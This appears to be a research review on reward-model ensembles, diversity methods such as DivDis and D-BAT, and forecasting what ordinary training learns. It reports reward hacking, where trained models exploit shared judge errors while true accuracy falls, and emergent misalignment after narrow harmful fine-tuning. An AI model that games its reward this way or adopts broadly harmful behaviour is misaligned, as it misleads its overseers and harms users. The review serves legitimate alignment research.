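A reward model scores a language model's responses. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which people preferred one, then use its scores to train the language model. They usually assume that the probability that people prefer response A to response B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward and σ converts any number into a probability. Several reward functions often fit the same preferences, so a language model can learn to give responses that score highly but that people would dislike, which researchers call reward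 hacking.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied whether groups of reward models prevent reward hacking. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times on human preferences. For any one task, the 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on data similar to their training data. But two models from different pretraining runs chose different best responses out of 16 more than half the time.

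In one test, the researchers generated several summaries of a Reddit post and kept the one with the highest reward. When the reward came from a single model, a larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than an ordinary one in 85.3% of cases. This rose to 87.3% with five models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed, and to 90% with five from different pretraining runs. Copies fine-tuned from one pretrained model therefore lacked some of the variation that separate pretraining runs produced.

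Even the five reward models from different pretraining runs shared some errors. When an assistant was trained on their average reward, about half of its answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8% of the human-preferred responses in the data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that training can produce responses very different from the original data, on which all the reward models make the same mistake.

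A simple calculation shows why adding more models may not help. If each of M models has an error with variance s², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

s² ( ρ + (1 − ρ)/M )

If the models' errors are independent, averaging five models reduces the variance to 20% of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces it only to 60%, and adding more models can't bring it below 50%. Averaging also can't remove a bias that all the models share, such as a preference for lists.

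Later work supports both the benefit and the limit. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if an averaged reward is close enough to the true reward on the original model's responses, the gains from training on the averaged reward carry over to the true reward. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites several studies showing that judges trained on related data share the errors that optimization exploits, so extra judges add little information. It also cites a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, in which using an ensemble to choose examples for people to label worked no better than choosing them at random.

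Using models from different developers may not be enough either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on math problems and rewarded it when four language models judged its solution correct. Three of the judges came from other developers, and the fourth was the model in training. That model's accuracy improved at first, then fell while its average reward kept rising.

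### Hypothesis Reweighting

Averaging reward models makes sense if their differences are errors, but it can hide a real conflict between people's preferences. In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) keep the alternatives separate and use a few labels to decide how much each should count. They attach 100 heads to a pretrained reward model, which adds only 0.03% more parameters to a 2-billion-parameter model.

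Each head is the sum of two small networks, one with fixed random weights and one that is trained. The trained network has to compensate for a different random function in each head, so the heads can all fit the training preferences but give different answers on other inputs. In the researchers' early experiments, explicit diversity penalties like those used in DivDis and by Teney and colleagues often produced diverse but inaccurate heads.

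For a new user or task, the method works as follows:

1. Collect a few pairs of responses, with a label for the preferred one in each pair.
2. Count the mistakes Lₖ that each head k makes on them.
3. Give each head a weight proportional to exp(−Lₖ), and use the weighted average of all the heads.

A head that makes one fewer mistake than another gets about 2.7 times the weight. If ten heads got all five labels right and the other 90 made two mistakes each, the ten would have 45% of the total weight. This update is gentler than the DivDis procedure, which keeps a single head.

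The researchers tested three reward models on RewardBench, a collection of 27 preference datasets, and chose new weights for each dataset. The last column of the table shows the accuracy of the best single head for each dataset, which they picked using the test labels.

| Reward model | Original | Equal weights | 1 label | 5 labels | 10 labels | Best head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 84.5% | 84.5% | 85.3% | 86.4% | 87.2% | 88.6% |
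| GRM-Gemma2-2B | 88.4% | 87.1% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 89.7% | 91.8% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 94.7% | 95.0% | 96.4% |

With one label per dataset, the second model did worse than the original. With five, it was only 0.1 points better, despite using 135 labels across the 27 datasets. Still, the last column shows that the lists contained better heads than the average suggests.

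One test used two datasets with conflicting preferences, one labeled for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. A model fine-tuned on the harmlessness data reached 73.3% accuracy on it, but only 32.1% on helpfulness. Reweighting the 100 heads raised harmlessness accuracy from 50.9% to 57.7% and lowered helpfulness accuracy by only about two points. Their harmlessness accuracy was still far below the fine-tuned model's, so the heads probably didn't include a good approximation of the harmlessness preferences.

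New weights also gave essentially no improvement on four datasets with other kinds of shift, such as wildlife photographs from new locations. Lee, Williams and colleagues suggest that the right answers for these datasets lie outside the range of the heads. The heads are also limited to the information that one trained network has kept, as are Rosenfeld and Garg's critics.

The method isn't designed to produce a list that a person can read. After 20 labels, about 43 of the 100 heads on average still had meaningful weight, so the result is a blend of many functions. The equal starting weights are a convenient choice, not an estimate of how often ordinary training would learn each function.

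### Several adapters for one model

An adapter is a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen language model. The most common kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. Adapters can change a model's internal processing as well as its final layer, so they can differ from one another in more ways than heads can. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which groups of LoRA reward models resisted reward hacking better than groups of linear heads.

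Recent experiments have trained several adapters for various purposes:

- *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) trains five adapters per dataset, each on a random resample of the training examples, to see how much the answers depend on choices the data do not settle.
- *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models* (2025) makes parallel adapters differ within one model to reduce false statements. They did better on hallucination tests than a single adapter with as many parameters.
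- Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembles of Low-Rank Expert Adapters*, divide the training data into clusters, train an adapter on each, and combine the most relevant ones for each new question.

The first of these comes closest to listing hypotheses, but resampling can't remove a perfect correlation. Every resample of the refund data would still contain only small, polite claims and large, rude ones, so all five adapters could learn the same rule.

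No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained several adapters on one ambiguous dataset to list the goals it supports, apart from comparisons between a narrow and a general solution to the same fine-tuning data. Researchers could feasibly start with the refund model, training several adapters on the past cases and using the DivDis loss on unlabeled claims, including small, rude ones and large, polite ones. For goals that show only in long answers or conversations, they would also need a measure of disagreement that separates a change of goal from a change of wording.

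## Does the list of hypotheses predict what an ordinary training run learns?

Most of the results so far measure whether a list contains the rule the developer intended. To predict an ordinary training run, the list has to contain the rule the run will learn, which may be different. On Waterbirds-CC, a list containing only a good bird classifier would be enough for deployment, but it would miss the background rule that ordinary training learned.

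A prediction needs both coverage and ranking. Coverage is the share of ordinary runs that adopt a hypothesis on the list. Ranking assigns each hypothesis a probability that a run adopts it. A list can have perfect coverage without any useful ranking. In the circles and squares example, a developer could write down all four rules that fit the data without training any models. Every run that fits the data would match one of those rules, but the developer still wouldn't know which one to expect.

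### How well do existing lists cover ordinary runs?

D-BAT trains its first model "in a classical way" (*Agree to Disagree*), so that model is the result of one ordinary run, not a prediction. If an ordinary run learns hypothesis i with probability pᵢ, the first model and another ordinary run learn the same hypothesis with probability Σᵢ pᵢ². A developer could get the same information by training one ordinary network without D-BAT.

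D-BAT improves coverage only if its later models match ordinary runs that the first model doesn't. They can add more when the ordinary runs are more evenly divided. If 95% of runs follow the background and 5% follow the shape, adding a shape classifier to a background classifier raises coverage from 95% to 100%. If the runs split evenly, it raises coverage from 50% to 100%.

DivDis trains every head with the disagreement loss, so its list includes the hypothesis an ordinary training run learns only if some head also learns it. On the task with points in a square, one of 20 linear heads did, and Lee and colleagues conclude that DivDis can cover the near-optimal functions with enough heads.

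Twenty heads were enough because the set of boundaries that fit the data is small. A line through the center of the square has only one adjustable number, its angle, and the angles that fit the data span 90 degrees. If 20 lines are evenly spaced over that range, any other line that fits differs from the nearest one on at most about 2% of the square. A plane through the center of a cube has two adjustable numbers, so the same spacing takes roughly 400 heads, and with four input features it takes roughly 8,000. Benoit and colleagues found that DivDis already performed worse at 64 heads.

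A short list can easily omit what a model learns in ordinary training. In the three-feature comparison, ordinary networks used a mix of the features, while each DivDis head moved toward using just one.

Lists can also contain hypotheses that ordinary training rarely or never adopts. In a variation on the square task, Lee and colleagues added noise along the horizontal axis, so that the vertical boundary made some errors on the training data and was harder to learn. One head still learned it. They present this as evidence that DivDis can "learn functions that ERM would not consider", where ERM is ordinary training. This result is useful to a developer who wants the vertical boundary, but it is a false positive for someone using the list to predict what an ordinary run learns.

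In *CoinRun*, one of the two reward functions, for reaching the right-hand end of the level, matched what the standard agent appeared to pursue. This is encouraging, but it is only one environment, and the result was already known because Langosco and colleagues had published the agents' failure two years earlier. The match is also approximate, since reaching the end, moving right and approaching the final wall are different goals that coincide on most levels, and the paper doesn't test which of them the reward function represents.

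### Why is the share of heads not a probability?

Suppose a developer trains ten models and three classify by shape. If the models come from independent ordinary runs, 30% is a reasonable estimate of how often such a run learns the shape rule. The same count from ten DivDis heads doesn't support that estimate, because each head's loss depends on what the other heads have learned.

In ordinary training, the shape and background rules fit the data equally well, and the network's inductive bias determines which one it learns. If one DivDis head already follows the background and the target data are balanced, a second head that copies it has a mutual information of 0.693 nats with the first. At the weight of 10 that Lee and colleagues often used, this adds a penalty of about 6.9. If the second head follows the shape instead, the penalty is zero. The disagreement loss can therefore push the second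 head toward the shape rule even if ordinary training would almost never find it.

Lee and colleagues argue that a strong simplicity bias need not make DivDis fail, because the heads can't all learn the simplest rule. But the same constraint means that one head can learn a rule that 99% of ordinary runs learn while another learns a rule that only 1% learn. With two heads, each rule gets a 50% share, however often ordinary runs learn it.

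The shares also depend on the choice of target data, which is another reason not to treat them as probabilities. Ordinary training doesn't use target data, so changing the target data can alter the list but not what an ordinary run learns. In the square task that Benoit and colleagues analyzed, the training data and the first model stay the same while the spurious ratio of the target data changes. Comparing ratios of 0 and 0.5, D-BAT finds the vertical boundary only at 0, and sequential DivDis finds it only at 0.5. Reading shares as probabilities would give the vertical boundary a 50% chance in two of these four combinations of method and ratio and no chance in the other two, although ordinary training is identical in all four.

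The listed hypotheses may still be reasonable candidates. Their agreement scores were high, even though, as Benoit and colleagues point out, the diversity loss could have destroyed the hypotheses' fit with the network's inductive bias. Those scores come from training networks directly on each hypothesis's labels, so they don't show whether a network would learn that hypothesis rather than an easier one that fits the same data. GoogLeNet, for example, could learn the photographs in MNIST-CIFAR but didn't use them when it could use the digits.

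When a dataset supports several hypotheses equally well, networks consistently learn some more readily than others. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, built training sets in which several cues predicted the label equally well. Their networks tended to rely on simple cues, such as color and, in pictures of faces, ethnicity. A developer without a ranking who gave every hypothesis the same probability would underestimate how likely a network is to learn these cues and overestimate the rest.

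### How could researchers test a forecast directly?

An experiment could measure both coverage and ranking:

1. Train the diverse models, identify the hypotheses they represent, and fix the list. Assign a probability to each hypothesis and to "none of these".
2. Train many ordinary models on the same data, with the same architecture and settings but new random seeds. Leave out any ordinary model that helped produce the list, such as D-BAT's first model.
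3. Test each ordinary model on inputs where the hypotheses conflict, and record which hypothesis it matches. Set the threshold for a match before seeing any results.
4. Calculate coverage and score the forecast.

The logarithmic score is a standard way to score probabilities. It is the average of −ln p over all runs, where p is the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. The score is in nats, and lower is better. A forecast that gives probability 1 to the outcome that occurs in every run scores zero. If a forecast gives probability 0 to an outcome that occurs even once, its score is infinite.

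Suppose a list contains hypotheses A, B and C, and that of 50 ordinary runs, 46 adopt A, three adopt B, none adopts C, and one matches nothing on the list. Coverage is then 49/50, or 98%. The table shows how several forecasts would score on these runs.

| Forecast | A | B | C | None | Score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is most likely | 10% | 70% | 10% | 10% | 2.186 |
| Equal probabilities | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1.386 |
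| One head per hypothesis, 2% for "none" | 32.7% | 32.7% | 32.7% | 2% | 1.175 |
| One earlier ordinary run, which adopted A | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.972 |
| Ten earlier ordinary runs, which all adopted A | 78.6% | 7.1% | 7.1% | 7.1% | 0.433 |
| Best constant forecast | 92% | 6% | 0% | 2% | 0.324 |

With equal probabilities, every run contributes ln 4, so the score is 1.386. A constant forecast uses the same probabilities for every run, and the best one matches the observed frequencies:

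−(0.92 ln 0.92 + 0.06 ln 0.06 + 0.02 ln 0.02) ≈ 0.324

Nobody can know these frequencies in advance, so 0.324 is a benchmark for judging the other forecasts. All six forecasts use the same list, so coverage is 98% in every row and doesn't distinguish a good ranking from one with most of the confidence on the wrong hypothesis.

The two forecasts from earlier runs start with one imaginary run for each outcome and then add the real ones. After one real run that adopted A, the probability of A is 2/5. This forecast scores much better than equal probabilities and requires only one ordinary training run. A diversity method meant to predict ordinary training should therefore be compared with forecasts from a few such runs, not just with equal probabilities. The method would be most valuable where even one full training run is too expensive to use as a trial.

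Fifty runs leave considerable uncertainty about rare outcomes. Even if 5.8% of runs would learn C, there is a 5% chance that none of the 50 would. The 95% confidence interval for coverage is about 89% to almost 100%.

A single training set is also not enough to evaluate a forecasting method, however many runs it includes. With three hypotheses to choose from, a random guess at the most common one would be right a third of the time. The chance of guessing correctly on three separate training sets is only 1 in 27, so researchers should repeat the test on many ambiguous datasets.

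### Has anyone run this test?

No published study appears to have tested whether a list from DivDis, D-BAT or a similar method predicts what an ordinary training run learns, although a small version of this test could exist in an appendix or a forum post. Several studies have carried out parts of it.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Half the training strings were properly nested, such as (()), and were labeled "true". The other half had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and were labeled "false". A network could therefore fit the training data by checking either whether the numbers were equal or whether the parentheses were properly nested.

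The researchers distinguished between these rules using 1,000 new strings, such as ))((, that have as many opening parentheses as closing ones but are not properly nested. The counting rule outputs "true" for all of these strings, and the nesting rule outputs "false". The researchers varied the number of layers, the width, the weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), the starting parameters and the order of the training data.

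A list of just these two rules would have covered all 60 one-layer networks trained with weight decay, since they all learned to count. It would have covered only 12 of the 30 networks (40%) trained without weight decay. The other 18 followed neither rule on the new strings. They output "true" if the string began with an opening parenthesis and "false" otherwise.

This outcome would have been hard to predict by listing simple rules that fit the training data. The first-symbol rule gets half the "false" training strings wrong, yet these networks were at least 99% accurate on strings like those in training. They must have used another rule on those strings and the first-symbol rule only on the new ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks learned the first-symbol rule early in training and later suppressed it only on familiar kinds of string.

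We can use these frequencies to calculate how D-BAT might perform. Suppose it used the 1,000 new strings as target data, and its second model contradicted the first on every one. If the first model counted parentheses, the second would follow the nesting rule, which none of the one-layer networks learned. If the first model used the opening symbol, the second would follow the reverse of that rule, and none of the networks learned that either. The second model would add no coverage in either case, so the list would cover an average of 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of runs.

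Replacing the second model with another ordinary run would raise average coverage to 76%, because two ordinary runs have a 48% chance of learning different rules and together covering every run. This calculation assumes that D-BAT fully achieves its objective, which may not happen in real training, but it shows how a model trained to disagree could predict what ordinary training learns less well than another ordinary run with a new random seed.

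For deeper networks, coverage also depends on what counts as a match. Of the 270 networks, 66 followed the counting rule on every new string and three followed the nesting rule on every one, for a total of 26%. Under a looser standard, which required only that a network stay within 20 percentage points of either rule late in training, 53% matched one of the two. An experimenter could therefore double the reported coverage by choosing the standard after seeing the results.

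The training settings also affected how often networks learned each rule. Weight decay made counting more common in networks with one or three layers and nesting more common in networks with two. A forecast therefore applies only to the architecture and settings it was made for.

Li and colleagues predicted how trained networks would answer new strings. They looked for attention patterns that tracked nesting on familiar strings. (Attention determines how much a transformer uses each part of its input.) Of the two- and three-layer networks with such a pattern, 96% answered "false", the nesting rule's answer, to more than half the new strings. Of all the networks that did so, 68% had such a pattern. This method needs a trained network, so it can't predict before training what a network will learn.

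*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) trained over 1,000 agents to investigate a result from Langosco and colleagues. In the original experiment, agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When they later chose between a red line and a yellow gem, they generally went to the gem, which suggested they had learned color instead of shape.

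The follow-up used a simpler maze, which reduced a training run from 40 hours of GPU time to 40 minutes. In the main experiment, the researchers trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed and tested each on 1,000 levels. They also measured competence, to distinguish a changed goal from a failure to navigate. A trained agent took about four steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for one that moved at random.

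Most agents again preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the gem. A list containing only "color" and "shape" doesn't explain this well. The agents receive images as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in the first two. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that agents that had learned to find the yellow line through the green channel went to the green line, while those that used the red channel went to the gem.

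They tested this idea with 100 new agents in mazes with black backgrounds. How strongly an agent preferred a green line to a red one accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and a red line. The color channel therefore explains much, but not all, of the behavior.

A forecasting test that uses only one kind of conflict can therefore make the list look more complete than it is. If researchers tested only a red line against a yellow gem, they would record most agents as following color and might consider the list nearly complete. They would need a second conflict, such as a green line against the gem, to discover that many of these agents had learned something more specific.

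Ramanauskas and Şimşek also made an informal forecast that failed. They trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the line appears in only one color channel, and expected no goal misgeneralization. But when these agents chose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the gem. The researchers could not explain why.

Some outcomes were also very rare. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. If one run in 512 produces such an agent, a test with 50 runs has about a 9% chance of including one.

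Two other studies come closer to testing a ranking. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, 2020) estimated how often gradient descent finds each function that fits a training set, and how often random parameters that fit the same data produce that function. The two probabilities were strongly correlated, although training settings caused smaller differences. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) had found similar agreement for functions with binary inputs and outputs.

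These comparisons test probabilities for individual functions, but not for a list produced by training diverse models. Researchers could use DivDis or D-BAT to find candidate hypotheses, then sample random parameters to estimate how likely each one is.

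## What else helps to say which hypothesis ordinary training will adopt?

Sampling random parameters is one way to rank a list of hypotheses. Researchers have also measured how consistently networks learn a hypothesis and how much the weights must change to learn it. Any of these measurements might supply the probabilities that DivDis and D-BAT leave out.

### The agreement score

The agreement score measures whether separate training runs extend a set of labels in the same way. Atanov, Filatov and colleagues (2022), in *Task Discovery*, calculate it for a hypothesis h as follows:

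1. Label a set of inputs with h's answers.
2. Train two new networks on these labels, changing only the random seed.
3. Count the share of unseen inputs on which the two networks agree.

The score is therefore

AS(h) = P( f₁(x) = f₂(x) )

where f₁ and f₂ are networks trained on h's labels and x is a random unseen input. This is one minus the disagreement rate that Jiang and colleagues used to estimate error.

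The inputs in the first step must include some on which the hypotheses disagree. All four rules for circles and squares agree on how to label the two training combinations, so training on those alone would give every rule the same score. A developer who has a list can use the models on it to label target data that include inputs on which the hypotheses disagree.

Atanov and colleagues divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five in 20 ways and compared these human labelings with 20 random ones. ResNet18 networks trained on the same human labeling agreed with each other on about 85% of unseen images. Those trained on the same random labeling agreed on close to half, as they would by guessing. The researchers then searched for other labelings that produced high agreement and found 32 that differed greatly from one another. Some seemed to follow colors, such as the blue of sky or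 water.

To find out which of two labelings a network learns, they tested every pair drawn from ten discovered labelings and four human ones. For each pair, they trained a network only on images where the two labelings agreed, then tested it on images where they conflicted. If one labeling's score was sufficiently higher, the network learned that one. According to a summary by Benoit and colleagues, pairing a human labeling with a higher-scoring discovered one reduced accuracy on the human labeling from about 80% to about 20%. Since the two labelings conflict on every test image, the networks' predictions must have matched the discovered one about 80% of the time.

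This is the most direct evidence that a score can rank hypotheses, because the researchers compared the score with what ordinary training learned. But the ranking failed when the two scores were close. The networks then matched each labeling on about half the test images. Yet in most cases two networks trained on the same data agreed with each other, because they had learned a third rule that was not in the pair.

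Two networks trained on h's labels can also get a high score without learning h, because both could extend the labels in the same wrong way. A developer can check for this by comparing the networks' answers on unseen inputs with those of the model on the list that represents h. In the other direction, Atanov and colleagues prove that if both networks match h on a fraction a of unseen inputs, the score is at least 2a − 1, so 95% accuracy guarantees a score of at least 0.9.

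Some high-scoring rules would also be hard for a person to notice. In one test, the label depended only on how green a single pixel was. This rule scored about 0.98, and accuracy hardly changed when the researchers replaced all the other pixels with noise. A person looking at the two classes would probably think the labels were random.

Scores also depend on the architecture. Across the human labelings, scores for ResNet18 and an MLP correlated at 0.8, but this fell to 0.17 when the researchers included labelings discovered with ResNet18. A developer should therefore calculate the score with the network that ordinary training will use.

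### Do DivDis and D-BAT hypotheses have different scores?

Benoit and colleagues calculated agreement scores for hypotheses that the two methods found without pretraining. For the random labeling, they kept the correct training labels and randomized the target data's labels.

| Labeling | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | CIFAR-10, MLP | CIFAR-10, ViT | Waterbirds, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended rule | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
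| Random | 0.63 | – | – | 0.55 |
| D-BAT | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| DivDis | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

A developer could use the score to discard an arbitrary labeling that happens to fit, but it is much less useful for ranking the other hypotheses. With ResNet18, the intended rule and the two discovered hypotheses score within 0.02 of one another, which is about the variation between runs. With the other networks, the discovered hypotheses score higher than the intended rule, which is consistent with their poor accuracy, but D-BAT and DivDis still score about the same.

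The comparison also lacks a separate score for the proxy that networks learn in ordinary training, which is the score a forecast would most need. On Waterbirds, hypotheses from pretrained networks scored 0.86 with both methods, although the DivDis hypothesis was far more accurate on the worst group. The researchers calculated those scores by training new networks from scratch, so they don't reflect how pretraining affects which hypothesis a network tends to learn.

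Benoit and colleagues used the score to choose the MLP's and the ResNet18's proxies for their experiment with swapped target data. They then refined the labelings by replacing the labels outside the training set with the predictions of ordinarily trained networks. The final match was therefore partly built in, so it is not a clean test of whether the score can forecast what a network learns.

### Volume in parameter space

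Suppose we draw a network's parameters at random and discard every draw that misclassifies a training example. The share of the remaining networks that express a function f is

P_B(f | S) = P(f) / Σ P(g)

where S is the training set, P(f) is the chance that random parameters express f, and the sum covers every function g that fits S. A function that takes up more of the parameter space has a higher probability. According to the volume hypothesis, gradient descent tends to find such functions mainly because there are more parameter settings that produce them.

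The four-weight network from the discussion of Ridge Rider shows how volume can differ from the result of training. Its output is u₁v₁s + 2u₂v₂b, where s is the shape and b the background. If we draw the weights from a normal distribution and keep those that fit the training data, about 64% of the networks follow the background and 36% the shape. Gradient descent from random weights of around 0.001 learns the background in well over 99% of runs. The volumes give the right order, but 64% is far below the rate at which training learns the background. Used as a forecast, they would have a logarithmic score of about 0.45 nats, compared with 0.69 for equal probabilities and nearly zero for the best constant forecast.

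Mingard and colleagues made this comparison for larger networks. They identified each function by its labels on a set of test inputs, trained between 10,000 and 1,000,000 networks, and counted how often each function appeared. They stopped training at the first pass through the data with perfect training accuracy, except in some runs that they deliberately continued. They estimated P_B with Gaussian processes, statistical models that give the same probabilities as random networks in the limit of infinite width.

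The strong correlation between the two probabilities held for several architectures on handwritten digits, clothing, film reviews and radar data, and for several variants of gradient descent. P_B varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude among functions that fit the training data, and training mostly found the few functions with high values. Changing the batch size (the number of examples per training step) altered the probabilities, but changing the step size could compensate.

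A close match over hundreds of orders of magnitude may still be too rough for a forecast, which might depend on whether a rule has a probability of 30% or 70%. The datasets were also not designed to contain a completely correlated proxy. To apply the method to a list, researchers would have to add up the probabilities of many functions for each hypothesis. With 100 test images, for example, 5,051 different functions classify by background with at most two mistakes.

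Later work disagrees about how well random sampling imitates gradient descent:

- *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) finds that extra width improves how networks trained by gradient descent generalize, but has little effect on randomly sampled networks. The tests used two-class tasks with few examples.
- Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, prove that random sampling generalizes worse as networks get wider and better as they get deeper. The 2024 experiments found that extra depth hurt generalization.
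- Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggest that earlier tests conflicted because they used different amounts of training data. In their own tests on networks with binary weights, the advantage of gradient descent generally shrank as the training set grew.

These papers mainly compare how well each procedure generalizes, not which of two rules it adopts. They still suggest that volume would be a less reliable guide for wide networks trained on little data.

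### Estimating the volume around one network

For a large network, random draws would almost never fit the data. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) instead starts from a trained network and estimates the volume of the surrounding region in which the network behaves almost identically. The method moves away from the trained parameters in a random direction until the average KL divergence from the original outputs reaches a limit, usually 0.01 nats. It repeats this in many directions and uses the distances r to estimate the volume, which is proportional to the average of rⁿ for a network with n parameters.

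This simple version greatly underestimates the volume. Suppose a region is an ellipsoid in a million dimensions, with a radius of 1 along half its axes and 100 along the rest. Its volume depends on the geometric mean of the radii, which is 10. But a random direction always has a large component along the short axes, so the measured distance is about 1.4, and the volume estimate is too small by about 850,000 orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling more often along flat directions, which they identify from information that the Adam training algorithm already stores.

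They estimate that the chance of randomly drawing a network equivalent to Pythia 31M, a small language model, is one in 10 to the power of 360 million. To test whether volume relates to generalization, they trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters on CIFAR-10. They trained one normally and gave the other an extra loss that made it do badly on a separate set of images while still fitting the training data. At the end of training, the second network had the smaller estimated volume, even when measured on training images on which the two networks behaved alike. But for much of training, until about step 30,000, it had the larger volume.

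A developer could apply the same measurement to an ordinary network and a D-BAT alternative, but the exponents are so large that turning the results into probabilities would be difficult. If two networks had volumes of 10^−5,000,000 and 10^−5,001,000, their exponents would differ by only 0.02%, but one network would be 10^1,000 times as likely as the other. Small errors in the estimates could therefore give the wrong hypothesis nearly all the probability in the forecast. A hypothesis may also occupy many separate regions, while the method measures only the one around a single network.

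Scherlis and Belrose say they don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes, and they think the strongest form of the volume hypothesis is probably false for real networks. They suggest measuring the set of starting parameters from which training leads to a given behavior. This measurement would give almost exactly the probability needed for a forecast, but they leave it to future work.

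### The cost of a narrow solution

Some language models become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on harmful examples from a single subject, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained to give bad medical advice may also give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The training data support at least two hypotheses: give bad advice in general, or only about medicine.

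Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, trained models on both and compared them. Ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice produced bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Adding good advice on other subjects did not produce a useful narrow model. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data, and the mixture that eliminated general misalignment also reduced bad medical answers to less than 5%.

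The researchers obtained the narrow model by penalizing the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original on non-medical questions. The narrow model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions. The penalty had to be strong, because with a weaker one some models appeared narrow but became broadly misaligned when they scaled up the learned weights.

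The comparison used three types of fine-tuning: a small LoRA adapter, a larger one, and a steering vector, which is a single list of numbers added to the model's internal activations. For each type, the researchers made three measurements.

| Measurement | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Scale the learned weights up or down and measure the training loss at each size | The general solution reached a lower loss with smaller weights |
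| Stability | Add noise to the learned weights | The narrow solution's loss rose faster |
| Reversion | Remove the KL penalty and continue training | The narrow model became broadly misaligned |

The stability test replaced the weights x with √(1 − ε²) x + ε y, where y is noise perpendicular to x and ε controls the noise's strength.

All three measurements favor the solution that ordinary fine-tuning adopts. But the researchers already knew which solution that was, so the study explains a known result rather than testing a forecast. The reversion test also requires continuing ordinary training, which is close to running the experiment that a forecast is supposed to replace.

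The general solution also fit the data better than the narrow one, with a lower training loss. In the comments on the post, one of the researchers suggested that the narrow model has to recognize medical questions and incurs a large loss when it misses one. For example, suppose the narrow model gives the training answer a probability of 0.9 on 98% of questions and 0.01 on the other 2%. Its average loss is 0.195 nats, compared with 0.163 for a general model that always gives the answer a probability of 0.85, even though the narrow model's average probability is higher. Another commenter doubted this explanation because language models are good at recognizing medical questions.

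The result may also depend on how the researchers made the data. They had GPT-4o write the bad advice under a system prompt that requested subtle misalignment. A commenter argued that a model can learn this short instruction more easily than a rule that applies only to some questions. The amount of data also mattered, since training the smaller adapter repeatedly on about four examples could produce a narrow model. Some models trained on very few examples gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin, an outcome that a list with only "narrow" and "general" would not include.

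*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced misalignment from narrow fine-tuning, but found it more brittle than earlier work had implied. A few aligned examples seemed to remove it almost immediately, until the researchers controlled for response length. Models then went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Their internal representations shifted back and forth whether alignment was improving or getting worse. Comparisons of narrow and general solutions should therefore control for response length before treating a difference in efficiency as a difference between goals.

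### Combining a list with a score

The agreement score is the best starting point for a forecast, because researchers have compared it with the choices that ordinary networks make. One simple way to turn scores into probabilities is

p(h) ∝ exp( β · AS(h) )

where β controls how strongly the forecast favors higher scores. If β is 20 and three hypotheses score 0.90, 0.85 and 0.70, reserving 10% for "none of these" leaves them with about 65%, 24% and 1%. Researchers would have to fit β on other ambiguous datasets, where they know what ordinary runs learned. They should also reserve more for "none of these" when the top scores are close, since networks in the tests by Atanov and colleagues often learned a third rule in such cases.

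Scoring hypotheses may take too much computation to be worthwhile. Scoring three takes six training runs, and six ordinary runs on the original data would show directly what training tends to learn. A shorter calculation may help. Atanov and colleagues found that an approximate score after 50 training steps had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the full score. They used it to search for labelings, so its value for forecasting would need a separate test.

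Nobody appears to have tried this combination on a list from DivDis or D-BAT.

### Evidence from reinforcement learning

There is even less evidence for reinforcement learning agents. The closest work is probably *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which extends a theory of parameter volume to policies by replacing loss with regret. The theory measures a solution's complexity by its local learning coefficient, λ. Near a good solution, the volume of parameters whose loss is within c of the best shrinks roughly as c^λ, so a solution with a lower λ keeps more volume as c gets smaller.

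In the usual form of this theory, an idealized Bayesian learner that has seen n episodes prefers the policy with the lowest value of

n · regret + λ ln n

Suppose a simple policy has a regret of 0.1 and a λ of 2, while a complex one has no regret and a λ of 10. The learner adopts the simple policy at first, then switches to the complex one after about 500 episodes. The researchers observed similar transitions in a grid world, where regret fell sharply as λ rose.

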